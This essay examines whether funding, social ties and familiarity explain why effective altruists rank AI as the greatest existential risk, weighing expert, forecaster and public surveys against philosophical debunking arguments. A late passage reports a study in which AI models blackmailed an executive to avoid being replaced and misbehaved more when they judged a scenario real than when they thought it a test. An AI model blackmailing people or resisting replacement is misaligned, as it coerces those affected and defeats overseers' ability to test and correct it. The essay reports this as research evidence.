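*Epistemics Part 1*, an essay from the blog Reflective Altruism, describes two ways money can narrow opinion without anyone intending it. Well-paid research posts attract scholars who would otherwise have studied something else. Funders also look for and reward work that resonates with them, so published opinion moves closer to their own even if every researcher is sincere. Both are forms of donor selection, applied to individual papers and careers rather than whole causes.

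The best-known complaint of this kind came from inside the field, from Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might increase harm. In a later version, they criticised what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It defines an existential catastrophe by the amount of future value lost rather than by human extinction, and it relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions. They argued that most people don't share these values, and that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the risks.

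When the paper came out, they described it as the most emotionally draining they had ever written. They had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether effective altruist funders would refuse to support them and their institutions.

Their account is evidence that people in the field feared the donors, but not that any donor threatened anyone. Fear alone can still suppress criticism, because a young researcher who expects the same few donors to pay for the next job may drop a critical paper without being asked to. Nobody can count how many papers went unwritten for this reason.

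However, there is also evidence of tolerance for criticism. Cremer and Kemp wrote their criticism at FHI, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, and the Cambridge centre, which Tallinn had co-founded, and they went on publishing. The Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 attack on the institute and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or not yet clearly answered in writing.

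Open Philanthropy also supported rival causes. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 for Global Animal Partnership, which rates the treatment of farm animals, and its biosecurity grants were much larger. These grants make it harder to argue that the funder recognised only one problem, but they didn't pay anyone to look for mistakes in the case for AI risk. A grant to a serious sceptic would be better evidence that Open Philanthropy's money left room for disagreement.

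### The fortunes of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site whose figures are best treated as approximate. The $330 million it had given to AI by 2023 would be about 8% of that, though the true share is probably higher because it has made more AI grants since. Its biosecurity grants would be about 6.5%. Most of its money has therefore gone to other problems.

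Tallinn gives a much larger share to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly his money, has given away $141 million since 2019. It gave $34.33 million in 2025, of which 86%, about $29.5 million, went to AI safety. That is more than three times what the Singularity Institute and MIRI took in between 2010 and 2015. Longterm Wiki puts Tallinn's fortune at about $900 million.

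The newest source of money is the AI companies. After 2020 Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic as a competitor. Effective altruists took jobs at both companies, and some who became rich as the companies grew are now giving part of their wealth to organisations in the movement. Longterm Wiki gives Anthropic's valuation in early 2026 as $380 billion. At that price, a 1% stake would be worth $3.8 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed in its history.

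Moskovitz's Facebook fortune and Tallinn's fund still account for the largest totals given here, and a company's valuation is little evidence of how much its staff have donated. It is therefore too early to conclude that this newer wealth pays for most work on AI safety. But if even a small part of these holdings reaches charities, the older donors may soon matter less.

Some of the organisations that receive this money evaluate or oversee the companies that made the donors rich, which creates a conflict of interest. A donor with shares in Anthropic could lose a great deal if an evaluator found its models too dangerous to sell, or if a government stopped their development. Even without asking for a favourable report, the donor could protect those shares by preferring, among many sensible proposals, the ones that let the company carry on. Critics within the movement worry that effective altruists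 are better at asking whether an organisation is cost-effective than whether their donors' interests have shaped what they count as cost-effective.

Such a bias would probably affect the choice of remedy more than AI's place among the risks. Campos and Schiff describe a split between people who want to stop the development of advanced AI until someone solves the technical problem and people who want to use ever better models to automate safety research. Both groups already regard AI as a grave danger, but the second is more enthusiastic about the strategies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and money from those companies' employees could easily strengthen it.

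The donors may also have better motives than their conflict of interest suggests. Many joined these companies because they worried about AI, and somebody who cared only about the value of his shares would have little reason to fund an outside group that looks for dangers in the product. An evaluator with several unrelated sources of income would still find it easier to publish bad news about Anthropic than one that depended on donations from the company's staff.

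## Do people outside this circle rank AI as high?

Donors, grantees and researchers who share friends and money could easily make the same mistake about AI. The sociological explanation would be weaker if people without ties to their circle also ranked AI first. Few surveys can test this well, because most have respondents rate the danger of AI but no other danger, and some were funded by the circle's own donors.

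### AI researchers

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Many of his colleagues seemed to agree, and Karnofsky had for a time taken their silence to mean they had a rebuttal they hadn't written down. Ng knew far more about building AI than Yudkowsky or Bostrom did, yet he thought the danger absurdly remote, which counts against a simple account in which familiarity with AI leads people to rank its risk high.

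An early survey fits the same pattern. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people from 2012 to 2014, all with some claim to expertise. Those in the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% among those in ordinary technical research.

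Still, Ng was not speaking for the whole field. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In the first survey, a year after Ng's remark, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad", for which the survey's example was human extinction.

The October 2023 round was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Nearly everyone answered the first question below, and each person also got one of the other three at random.

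| What might happen | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that outdo people at every task turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

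The third answer was twice as high as the second, though it should have been no higher, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Evidently most respondents did not have a precise figure in mind, and the medians are better read as "unlikely, but far from negligible".

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of those asked about other people's concerns about AI, 55% thought these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

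Their 5% is half of Ord's figure for AI, but Grace and colleagues didn't ask about pathogens or nuclear war, so the survey doesn't show whether AI researchers rank AI first. Respondents did compare eleven worries about AI itself. Most respondents (86%) thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make things such as engineered viruses. The danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom made famous, a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly, came seventh by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned.

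### Did the funders get the answer they wanted?

Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for this survey. Grace and colleagues thank Tallinn, MacAskill and Max Tegmark, among others, for their help. Some of the 2022 invitations carried the names or logos of FHI and MIRI. Because of these connections, the survey is not an independent check on the circle's beliefs, however carefully its organisers worked.

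In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace explains that the survey invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted took part, and 95% of those who started reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The most useful check is the median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. It was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure.

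*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports much higher answers to a similar question from people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. They answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 50%.

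Grace's reply to the charge of pleasing funders is less convincing. She writes that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there was little incentive to do anything extra for it. But it may have been easy to find because funders liked the earlier surveys' results. Still, she has kept nearly the same questions since 2016, and it is hard to see how a donor could have influenced thousands of strangers' answers to them. Donors' preferences more plausibly affected which questions anyone asked. A funder worried about AI will pay to learn what AI researchers think of AI, and may never think to ask them about smallpox.

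### Knowing AI and knowing the arguments

A smaller survey helps to explain why experts disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. They fell roughly into two camps: one regarded AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to act as an agent with a drive to preserve itself. Karnofsky and Tallinn had argued over the same distinction in 2011.

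The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety ideas. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that machines with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

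Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts more widely. That may be right, but knowing a subject's terms doesn't make someone right about it. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show whether reading about it made them afraid. The sample was also uneven, because most of its safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

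These results make the familiarity account more specific. Fear of AI seems to correlate with knowing the literature on AI risk, much as it correlated with attachment to the community in the surveys of LessWrong and effective altruism. It seems to have little correlation with knowing how to build AI.

People who already work on AI risk do tend to worry more about dangers familiar from their own field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked people in AI safety and governance which kinds of AI disaster worried them most. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy leaned towards war and deliberate misuse, while people in technology leaned towards machines that pursue the wrong objective, by something like 10% against 15%. A person's job may therefore slightly affect which AI disaster worries them most, but the critics' argument needs a much larger effect.

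### Forecasters who had no reason to care

The best comparison of AI with other dangers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It involved 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts.

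The medians below come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Hadshar and Williams. Hadshar also wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| An engineered pathogen does so | 0.8% | 3% |
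| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed enormously about the size of the danger from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not materially change either side's views, though both had incentives to share their best arguments. This counts against the simplest form of the persuasion account, because intelligent outsiders heard the case for fearing AI from people who believed it and mostly kept their own estimates.

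Superforecasters still ranked AI first. They thought it was 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction and about five times as likely as nuclear war, which they gave a 0.074% chance of doing so. Ord's estimate for AI is about 26 times theirs, but only three times his own estimate for engineered pathogens. The experts' ratio was also three.

Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. AI ranked first only for extinction, the outcome longtermists care about most.

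One weakness of the ranking is that participants debated AI for months but never had to defend a figure for pathogens as an extinction risk. The funders worried that discussing engineered plagues might give somebody ideas, so the institute kept the questions about pathogens wiping out humanity out of the main tournament. Participants answered them privately in surveys before and after it. Debate might have raised or lowered the 0.01% figure.

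The Forecasting Research Institute has also received grants from Open Philanthropy. But the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would not have helped a funder who wanted AI to look frightening.

Not all the participants were outsiders, either. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some recruiting went through the movement's forum and organisations that work on existential risk. Commenting on the biology results, Williams and her colleagues at the institute said their biology experts were probably more worried than the profession at large. The superforecasters are therefore the better test of what outsiders think. Even they may have met the arguments for fearing AI before 2022, because Bostrom's and Ord's books had been out for years by then.

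### Did experts exaggerate their own field's danger?

AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction, and the nuclear and biology experts gave it 2%. The margins of error overlap so widely that the difference may be due to chance. If familiarity made people exaggerate the danger they know, the gap should have been much larger. The highest estimate, 4.75%, came from the 15 people who studied existential risk in general. As with Field's respondents, working on existential risk seems to have mattered more than knowing about computers.

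The familiarity effect seemed stronger among biologists. Their median estimate for extinction by an engineered pathogen was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, whereas AI experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Only seven biologists answered that question after the tournament, so the gap could be much smaller in a larger group. Their 1% was still lower than the 2% that nuclear and biology experts together gave to AI. These results don't support the expectation that biologists would put pathogens first, though a sample from an ordinary public health conference might.

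The organisers also asked participants how they would divide money between the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 on top of existing world spending. When asked to allocate $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI by the end of the tournament. They apparently favoured AI for extra money partly because so little had been spent on it, which is also how effective altruists justify much of their spending.

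### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on deep learning, and in 2018 they shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. For most of their careers, neither was known for fearing that AI could cause human extinction. Both publicly changed their minds in 2023, when language models proved far more capable than they had expected. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the danger.

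They are the most impressive converts because they had long reputations in the field and did not need grants from longtermists. But they can't have caused AI's high rank, because longtermists had ranked it high years before they converted. Their knowledge of AI doesn't easily explain their change of mind either. They had that expertise for decades without being frightened, and LeCun, who has much the same expertise, believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field.

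Hinton and Bengio signed the best-known public warning, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety released in May 2023. It says that preventing extinction by AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 AI experts and public figures signed, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). The statement does not rank AI above pandemics, so a signatory could believe that a pathogen was more likely to end humanity. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center, which probably amplified the warning by helping to get it written and noticed, but Hinton would have held the same opinion without the grant.

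### Who profits from the fear?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and critics suspected a commercial motive. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. It may also hope for rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Later in 2023, Ng accused some large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with free, open-source models.

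Other critics allege that companies deny the danger out of self-interest, because doing so helps them avoid inspections, delays and lawsuits and can keep investors calm. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its models and would have suffered under strict licensing. These interests don't make LeCun insincere, and the same is true of Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic.

Financial interests could lead AI researchers in industry to overstate or understate the risk, so their answers are worth comparing with those of researchers outside it. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among researchers both in industry and in universities. Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were only 18 of them. If commercial interest affects what researchers believe, the effect looks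 small and may make them more likely to dismiss the risk. Anonymous questionnaires cannot test whether it affects what chief executives say in public.

The wish to promote or protect a product explains little of AI's rise up the list of existential risks before 2020. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI before DeepMind or OpenAI existed, and they had no product.

### The public

People with no connection to the subject rank AI much lower. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked the British public to choose up to three causes from a list.

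| Cause of extinction | Named unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

AI ranked below the same four dangers in both polls, though Rethink Priorities belongs to the effective altruism movement and YouGov is an ordinary commercial pollster. In smaller polls in the United States and the Netherlands, 7% and 11% of people named AI unprompted.

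This is the best evidence so far that ranking AI first depends on belonging to a particular group, or at least on having read what that group reads. It is weaker evidence that the group is wrong, because the public also put asteroids above AI, although astronomers have tracked most of the large ones and the risk is tiny. People probably named the disasters they had seen in the news or in films, and many had just lived through a pandemic.

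When asked for a number, the public can sound more frightened than the experts. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. Such estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers asked American graduates for odds ("1 in how many?") and first gave them examples such as the chance of dying by lightning, their estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. How people rank dangers is probably a better guide to their beliefs than any percentage they give.

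### What has happened since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that now have answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI's abilities, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July.

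Across the tournament's participants, the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the experts' short-term accuracy does not show that they were right about extinction. The superforecasters' answers suggest that they should now be more worried, though. Those who completed a final survey after the tournament gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction by AI this century, and 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. A forecaster who now thinks such AI is nearly certain by 2070 should move most of the way to 1%, which is still a tenth of Ord's estimate.

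AI has also misbehaved in the way the early writers predicted. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 AI models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. In another version, they asked Claude to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it concluded that it was being tested. Models may therefore behave well in tests partly because they think they are being observed.

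Anthropic ran these tests itself, and critics accuse such companies of exaggerating the danger, but it published its code so that outsiders could repeat the tests. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that machines would become very capable and that some would pursue a goal by means their makers had not wanted. The results support these parts of their argument, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted in 2015.

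The claim that AI capable of blackmail in an invented office could also end humanity still rests on argument, not observation, and the tests don't show whether AI is more dangerous than a pathogen. Progress in AI may increase both risks. Some forecasters in the tournament expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, and others thought AI might kill people by releasing one. Someone who feared engineered plagues most in 2020 could conclude from AI's progress since then that such plagues have become easier to design.

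## If the explanation is right, are the arguments any weaker?

Even if the critics are right that AI came first mainly because of who the founders, members and donors were, AI could still be the greatest danger. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) cites speculation that Karl Marx owed his ideas about alienation to a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Even if he did, anyone who rejects those ideas has to find a fault in his reasons for them. Likewise, what Bostrom studied and who paid his salary don't affect the soundness of his argument that a machine with the wrong goals could kill everyone.

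But the origin of a belief sometimes matters. A belief chosen by flipping a coin is unjustified, because coins have no connection with the truth. It may be true by luck, but a person who learns that she got it from a coin no longer has a reason to hold it. Philosophers call such a discovery an undermining defeater, which removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite one.

Kahane sets out the general form of a debunking argument. Its causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes something. Its epistemic premise is that the process doesn't track the truth. If both are correct, the belief is unjustified.

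For AI, the epistemic premise is easy to grant when the charge is about a donor's tastes. Peter Thiel's taste for ambitious technology has nothing to do with which danger is greatest. The premise is less obvious when the charge is about familiarity, since people who know computers may be better at judging what computers could do.

The causal premise is much harder to establish, because Kahane requires the explanation to rule out any contribution from something that does track the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, Bostrom might have had less time to think about superintelligence without James Martin's money, but that is no reason to doubt his conclusions. An irrelevant cause may also draw someone's attention to a good argument, as Yudkowsky's wish to build an AI probably drew his to the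 question of what goals such a machine would have. And a person who first believes something for a bad reason may later find good ones.

The critics therefore have to show that people came to fear AI almost entirely because of their social background. The histories of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Karnofsky don't show this. That explanation is more plausible for a member who began to fear AI while making a new set of friends.

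Kahane thinks debunking is most powerful when people run out of reasons and rely on intuition. He is writing about values, but estimates of risk can also rest on intuition. Ord estimates a 20% chance that humanity would fail to stay in charge of machines more intelligent than humans, based on his own judgement rather than a calculation. If his social circle fully explained why he chose 20% rather than 2%, little would remain to support the number, but the argument that such machines would be hard to control would be unaffected.

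### Can a belief have both social causes and good reasons?

Carey and Matthews wrote as if people feared AI either because of their backgrounds or because of the arguments. David Bloor, who helped develop an approach to the sociology of science called the Strong Programme at Edinburgh University, rejected that kind of choice. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) he proposed four principles, which the university course slides *SOCI 325* quote. The best known, symmetry, is that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs.

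Philosophers often took Bloor to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he answered that he had asked only for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. He called it indefensible to read the Strong Programme as a claim that evidence doesn't influence scientists. In an earlier essay, Bloor argued that social factors are part of how scientists give their experience of nature a shared meaning, so these factors don't compete with that experience. One of his examples is Lavoisier, who was a skilled and highly motivated operator in the politics of French science and was also right about oxygen.

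On Bloor's view, finding social causes for the fear of AI would not count against it, because a lack of fear has social causes too. Someone who asks why LessWrong's members worried about superintelligence should also ask why most AI researchers kept quiet about it before 2015. Karnofsky's impression was that some were afraid of looking unserious, which is also a social cause and is no more evidence about the danger of AI than a donor's enthusiasm is.

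The philosopher Larry Laudan thought symmetry went too far. As Feher (1996) explains, Laudan called a belief rational if the person could give reasons for it and had those reasons before adopting it. He thought those reasons explain the belief, and that social causes are needed only to explain beliefs people did not reason their way to. Karnofsky is close to Laudan's ideal case because he had said in advance what evidence would change his mind, so Laudan would see little need to ask whether Karnofsky's housemates influenced him.

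Feher objects that people usually have reasons for bad beliefs too. Her example is someone who believes there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. He reached his belief by reasoning, so he passes Laudan's test, but we would still want to know why the inference seemed sound to him. Laudan himself allowed that sociologists could study why a culture counts certain things as good reasons.

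Many effective altruists think a danger such as AI deserves money if its probability, multiplied by the number of future lives at stake, is large enough. The Sloan Foundation spent ten years on biosecurity without estimating the risk. Both could give reasons for what they did. A sociologist could usefully study why the multiplication persuades one group and hardly occurs to the other, but the study would not show whether the multiplication is a good guide to spending.

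Matthews criticized the movement in the order Laudan would recommend. He first argued that the case for AI depended on probabilities nobody could measure, and then blamed the movement's demographics for its failure to notice. The commenter who joked about potato farming didn't think the arguments were plainly wrong, but suspected the believers anyway. Laudan would consider that suspicion premature, but Bloor would think it reasonable to look for social causes, as long as the commenter was equally curious about why other people don't fear AI.

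### When should learning about an influence lower confidence?

*You just believe that because* (White 2010) takes its title from a phrase that usually introduces an insult, but it starts with a harmless example. White believes his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) examines a more troubling case, that of the philosopher G. A. Cohen. In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic statements, whose truth depends on the facts. Harvard students mostly rejected the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen thought Harvard was just as good a place to learn philosophy,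 so he had to wonder whether he accepted the distinction only because he had studied at Oxford.

White thinks such worries really come from disagreement. If equally able people reject your view after considering the same arguments, you have reason to doubt it, and learning that you hold it because of where you went to university gives you no further reason. Vavova disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, no one would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs.

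She imagines an experiment in which volunteers watch a short video and then read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data compelling and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half of the volunteers saw a video with hidden cues that made them find the data convincing. They won't tell her which half she was in. She can't reassure herself by remembering how good the data were, because they would have seemed just as good if the cues had influenced her. The experimenters can't rule out that somebody has influenced them too, but they have no particular reason to think so, whereas the volunteer has a 50% chance of having misread the data.

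Vavova argues that you should revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. You might need to lower your confidence, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the influence has affected you. She rejects a stricter rule that would make people doubt every belief unless they could independently prove themselves reliable. White had warned that such a rule leads to doubting almost everything, since everyone has to rely on their own reasoning at some point.

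Someone who ranks AI first may realise that she would probably have ranked something else first if she had joined an astronomy forum instead of LessWrong. To apply Vavova's rule, she has to set aside the arguments about AI and ask how reliable her community is. One reason to doubt it is that its early leaders included almost no biologists. Another is that its keenest members tend to agree with Yudkowsky about quantum mechanics as well as AI. But it is somewhat reassuring that the programmers on LessWrong were hardly more likely than the other members to name AI as the greatest killer.

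Her situation also differs from Cohen's. Oxford and Harvard taught the same arguments, while most people on an astronomy forum had probably never read the case for fearing AI. Chance may have brought her to LessWrong, but what she read there could still be good evidence. A man who happens to sit next to a doctor on a train and learns that his mole looks dangerous has no reason to ignore the advice just because they met by chance.

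The 2022 forecasting tournament is closer to Cohen's case, because its experts and superforecasters had heard each other's arguments about AI and still disagreed. Under Vavova's rule, both sides should have become less sure of their estimates unless they had independent reasons to think the other side less reliable. In one of her versions of the story, for example, Cohen may keep his view because Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students simply followed him. But both groups in the tournament thought AI was more likely than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Their disagreement is therefore a better reason to doubt anyone's estimate of the risk from AI than to doubt that AI ranks above pathogens.

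Sometimes an influence on a belief is worrying but not bad enough to justify giving up the belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and thinks they give people a reason to investigate further. A funder in this position could keep making grants for AI safety while paying people from other fields to look for mistakes in the case for it.

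### Judging the arguments and trusting the community

How much this matters to someone depends on why they fear AI. One reader of *Superintelligence* may have worked through its premises and looked for objections. If she learns that a fortune made in computing paid for Bostrom's institute, she can check the premises again. Another person may never have read the book, and may believe AI is the greatest danger because hundreds of clever people think so. His evidence is their opinion, so he needs to know how they came to hold it.

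Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on a similar point. If evolution would have given everyone a certain attitude whether or not it was justified, then the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. Kahane's other example is closer to recruitment. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any pleasant experience, and most philosophers think that our reluctance to plug in refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Tim Mulgan distrusts this consensus because many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and few of those students become philosophers. An institute for existential risk could reach a consensus on AI in the same way, if the students who doubted the danger chose other careers.

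An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence such a consensus might provide. Suppose that, before hearing anyone's opinion, you think there is a one in four chance that AI is the greatest existential risk. Suppose also that a neutral community would rank AI first 70% of the time if it were the greatest risk, and 10% of the time if it weren't. A community already inclined to rank AI first would do so 90% of the time if it were the greatest risk, and 60% of the time if it weren't.

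In 1,000 hypothetical worlds like this one, AI is the greatest risk in 250. The neutral community correctly ranks it first in 175 of those, and wrongly ranks it first in 75 of the other 750. It therefore ranks AI first in 250 worlds in total and is right in 175 of them, or 70%. The disposed community ranks AI first correctly in 225 worlds and wrongly in 450, so it is right in only 225 out of 675, or about 33%.

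| Invented community | Ranks AI first if AI is the greatest risk | Ranks AI first if it isn't | Your estimate after hearing that it ranks AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Disposed towards AI | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Ranks AI first regardless of the facts | 90% | 90% | 25% |

The disposed community is more likely than the neutral one to notice when AI is the greatest risk. Its opinion is weaker evidence because it so often says AI is the greatest risk when it isn't. But its opinion still raises the chance that AI is the greatest risk from 25% to 33%. The chance would stay at 25% only if the community paid no attention to the facts.

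AI could also stay at the top of your list with a 33% chance of being the greatest risk. Suppose you had begun by giving engineered pathogens a 35% chance, AI 25%, and all other dangers 40% between them. If the disposed community's bias towards AI is the same whichever other danger is really the greatest, its opinion lowers the figure for pathogens to 31%, just below AI's. You would have the same ranking that the neutral community could have given you, but much less confidence in it.

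Usually nobody knows which kind of community they are dealing with. If you think the two kinds are equally likely, learning that the community ranks AI first should raise your estimate to 43%. That is below the midpoint between 33% and 70% because a community that ranks AI first has a 73% chance of being the disposed kind.

A second opinion from a separate, neutral group would raise the chance from 33% to 78%. Another hundred members of the original community would add much less, because whatever disposed the first members towards AI probably affected the new ones too. The superforecasters are the nearest example of a second group, though they were not wholly separate from the first. Having already read Bostrom or Ord would matter only if they had trusted the authors instead of judging the arguments.

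Most people judge some claims for themselves and take others on trust. A programmer might decide for herself that a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but rely on other people's estimates of how soon anyone will build one. If she learns that her community is inclined to worry about AI, she should trust its estimates less, but she needn't change her mind about the danger of wrong goals.

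### Unequal search

Someone who judges every argument for herself can still be misled if other people decided which arguments got written. While discussing White's view, Vavova mentions that intelligent, articulate philosophers can make a compelling case even for a false claim. They can also make a better case for one true claim than for another by working on it longer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI and engineered pathogens are equally dangerous, and that anyone who spends a few years studying either has a 5% chance of finding a compelling new argument that it could end humanity. If 100 people work on AI and ten on pathogens, the AI group will find five such arguments on average and has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The pathogen group has a 40% chance of finding at least one. A careful reader could assess everything in print correctly and still conclude that AI was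 the greater danger.

Neither she nor the researchers would have reasoned badly. Laudan could explain her belief entirely by her reasons, and each argument would be as good as it seemed. But she would be wrong to treat the published arguments as a fair sample of the arguments that exist. Vavova's rule does apply here, because knowing how many people worked on each danger is an independent reason to doubt the comparison.

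The search does seem to have been unequal. Most of the money for defence against disease went on things like vaccines and emergency planning, and few people were paying researchers to work out whether a pathogen could kill everyone. Researchers who do work it out may have to keep their best arguments to themselves, because a convincing account of how a plague could end humanity might help somebody make one. That worry kept the questions about extinction by pathogens out of the tournament's debates. The public arguments for fearing pathogens may therefore be weaker than the ones researchers have kept private.

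One reason not to discount the arguments about AI too heavily, though, is that researchers may have turned to AI because the early work looked promising. Bostrom, for one, turned to it while writing a book about catastrophic risks in general. If many others also chose AI after comparing it with other risks, the number of people working on it is some evidence of the danger.

When more people examine an argument, they can also find more of its mistakes. An argument that has survived years of serious criticism deserves more trust than one nobody has criticized. How much more depends on whether people were really trying to refute it, and some who might have tried were afraid of losing their funding.

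A funder could test fairly cheaply whether the arguments about AI are more developed because more people have worked on them. It could pay a few capable people with no stake in either field to spend a year building the strongest case that engineered pathogens are the greater danger, and ask biosecurity specialists to review any sensitive parts in private. If the case improved a lot, neglect probably explains much of the gap between the two literatures. If it barely improved, the gap is more likely to reflect a real difference between the dangers.

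### The critics have backgrounds too

Another of Bloor's four principles, reflexivity, requires sociologists to be willing to explain their own beliefs in the same way as everyone else's. Kahane likewise warns that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking.

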